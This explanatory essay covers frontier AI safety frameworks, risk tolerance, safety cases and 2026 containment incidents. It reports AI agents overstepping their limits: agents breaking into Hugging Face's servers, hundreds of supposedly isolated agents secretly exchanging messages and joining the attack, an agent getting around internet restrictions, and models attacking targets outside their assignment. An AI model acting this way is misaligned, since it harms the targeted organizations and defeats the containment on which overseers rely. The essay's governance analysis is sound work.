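In late 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, checked how far companies had gone in stating acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. Mistral AI and five other signatories had published none. The researchers gave each framework a score from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

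Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by adopting each other's best practices.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Most companies described outcomes they wanted to avoid, and Meta listed specific ones, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI set its figure at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. None of them gave the probability they would accept or documented how they had arrived at their tolerance, and almost none mentioned outside advice or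 public input.

None of the frameworks set a measurable target for safeguards either, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass the filters. Without such a target, nobody can fill in the second or third column of the table above, and a statement that safeguards are "sufficient" has no clear meaning.

These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company that does careful work without describing it scores badly, and one that ignores its promises can score well. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety documentation it had promised. A company could also score well on risk tolerance by stating a tolerance that most people would find appalling. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a framework that SaferAI had helped to develop, and SaferAI had advised G42, one of the 12 companies. The scores for individual companies are open to argument,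 but anyone can read the frameworks to check that they give no probabilities.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Companies have had to act before they knew whether a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. In February 2026, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated that model as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution.

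The same question arose with GPT-6 Astra about OpenAI's highest level, "Critical". In August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. It classified the model as Critical on 1 September and two days later began a limited release that gave only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities.

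This rule reverses the usual burden of proof. Safeguards apply when the developer doesn't know enough about a model's risks, and the developer has to produce evidence to remove them. Unlike a rule that requires only that a model probably complies, it also encourages good testing, because developers who leave the uncertainty unresolved must keep the safeguards.

Nobody can rule out a capability with complete certainty, so the rule needs a level of doubt at which it stops applying. A risk threshold can set that level. Suppose the invented model would enable Harm B with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year if it had a dangerous capability, and one in a million if it did not. If *q* is the chance that it has the capability, the mean frequency is *q*/1,000 + (1 − *q*)/1,000,000. This stays within the limit of 1 in 10,000 as long as *q* is below about 9.9%, so the developer would have to show that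 *q* is below that figure to "rule out" the capability. If the frequency with the capability were 1 in 100 a year instead, she would have to show that *q* is below about 1%.

OpenAI has not published a figure of this kind for Astra. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders can see that OpenAI restricted access, but they have no stated level of risk to judge the restrictions against. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, an article in The Next Web (September 2026), reports that a pre-release version attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, so the figure describes what the model might do if the filters failed.

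### What the 2026 incidents changed

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, which was strong evidence about containment. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A risk estimate that treated the agents as independent would have been badly wrong.

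One escape can change an estimate far more than a year without one. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that a laboratory's containment is strong, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape each year, and a 10% chance that it is weak, with a 1 in 10 chance each year. Her probability that containment is weak falls only to 9.1% after a year without an escape, but rises to about 92% after a year with one (0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001)). She should not raise her estimate for Harm B by the same proportion, since breaking into a server is very different from making a weapon.

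The incident also led OpenAI to pause some of the training for its latest models for two weeks and keep its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). Anadolu Agency reported that Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

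Another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September. OpenAI then said it would pause any training, testing or other use of its most capable models that involved access to tools. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

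A safety standard that applied only to released products would not have required these decisions, because all of the harm came from tests and training. SB 53 and the Code both cover these earlier stages, which now looks like one of their better features. The pauses were also improvised. A company that had decided in advance which kind of escape would stop its training, and for how long, would not have had to decide during a crisis.

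### Learning or moving the limit

A company that revises its rules after new evidence may be learning, or it may be loosening them to pass a product that would otherwise fail. Suppose the invented model has a mean estimate of 5 in 10,000 a year, five times the limit. The developer could release it after a better study lowered the estimate to 2.7 in 100,000, which would be learning, or after she raised the limit to 1 in 1,000, which would be a decision to accept more risk. Customers get the same model either way, so an outsider can tell which happened only if the developer published both the estimate and the limit beforehand.

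Companies that publish no numbers are harder to judge. Stelling and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind dropped several precise definitions from its framework in September 2025. For example, an earlier version mentioned models that double the pace of AI research, while the new one referred to "substantially accelerating" it. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft but removed them from the August 2025 version. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. xAI may have had a good reason for the change, such as finding the tests misleading, but given the timing, it should explain why it made it.

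The Code does not require signatories to publish such an explanation, but each updated framework must include a changelog saying how and why it changed. A reader of the changelog could ask whether the stated reason would also have led the company to tighten its rules if the evidence had pointed the other way. If a company discards a test as unreliable only when its model fails, it is probably moving the limit.

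Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 is a clearer case because the company argued for it in public. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others went ahead. The new policy also introduced Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models.

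Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, told Time he worried that if clear thresholds were replaced, danger might grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Stelling and colleagues add that rules tied to competitors, such as a baseline that includes rivals' models, can let standards fall at all the companies together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has replied that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

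Anthropic justified the rewrite by pointing to its rivals' behaviour rather than to new evidence that its models were less dangerous, so the rewrite changed how much risk the company would accept in a race. That may be defensible, and Anthropic's openness lets others debate it, but the change should not be treated as evidence that the old limit was too strict. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Its pauses in August show that it will still stop some work voluntarily, but no rule requires such pauses, so the public cannot rely on them.

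### Safety cases

A developer without a reliable risk estimate can instead present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "the yearly chance of Harm B is below 1 in 10,000", and divides it into smaller claims that can be supported with tests or analysis.

Stelling and colleagues list three common kinds of argument: inability (the model cannot do the dangerous thing), control (safeguards would prevent harm even if it could), and alignment (the model is unlikely to attempt harm). Inability is the simplest to test, but it fails as soon as a model becomes capable enough. Alignment is not enough for Harm B, because the person asking for help, not the model, intends the harm.

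Writing the argument down lets a critic challenge a particular step. A control argument for the agents in OpenAI's July test would probably have included the claim that they could not communicate with each other. A reviewer could have asked for evidence of that claim and looked for a channel the designers had missed.

A case can be weak even when each of its claims is well supported. Suppose the case for the invented model rests on four independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, and fails if any of them is false. The chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the frequency is 1 in 100,000 when the case is sound and 1 in 1,000 when it fails, the overall frequency is about 1.9 in 10,000, nearly twice the limit. Each claim would have to be about 97.6% likely for the model to meet the limit.

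The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had already assumed the Nimrod was safe, so they treated the work as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. An AI developer with a release date has at least as strong a reason to assume that its model is safe.

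An independent reviewer can look for what the authors missed if the developer gives her access and lets her publish her findings. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks, and none included a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.
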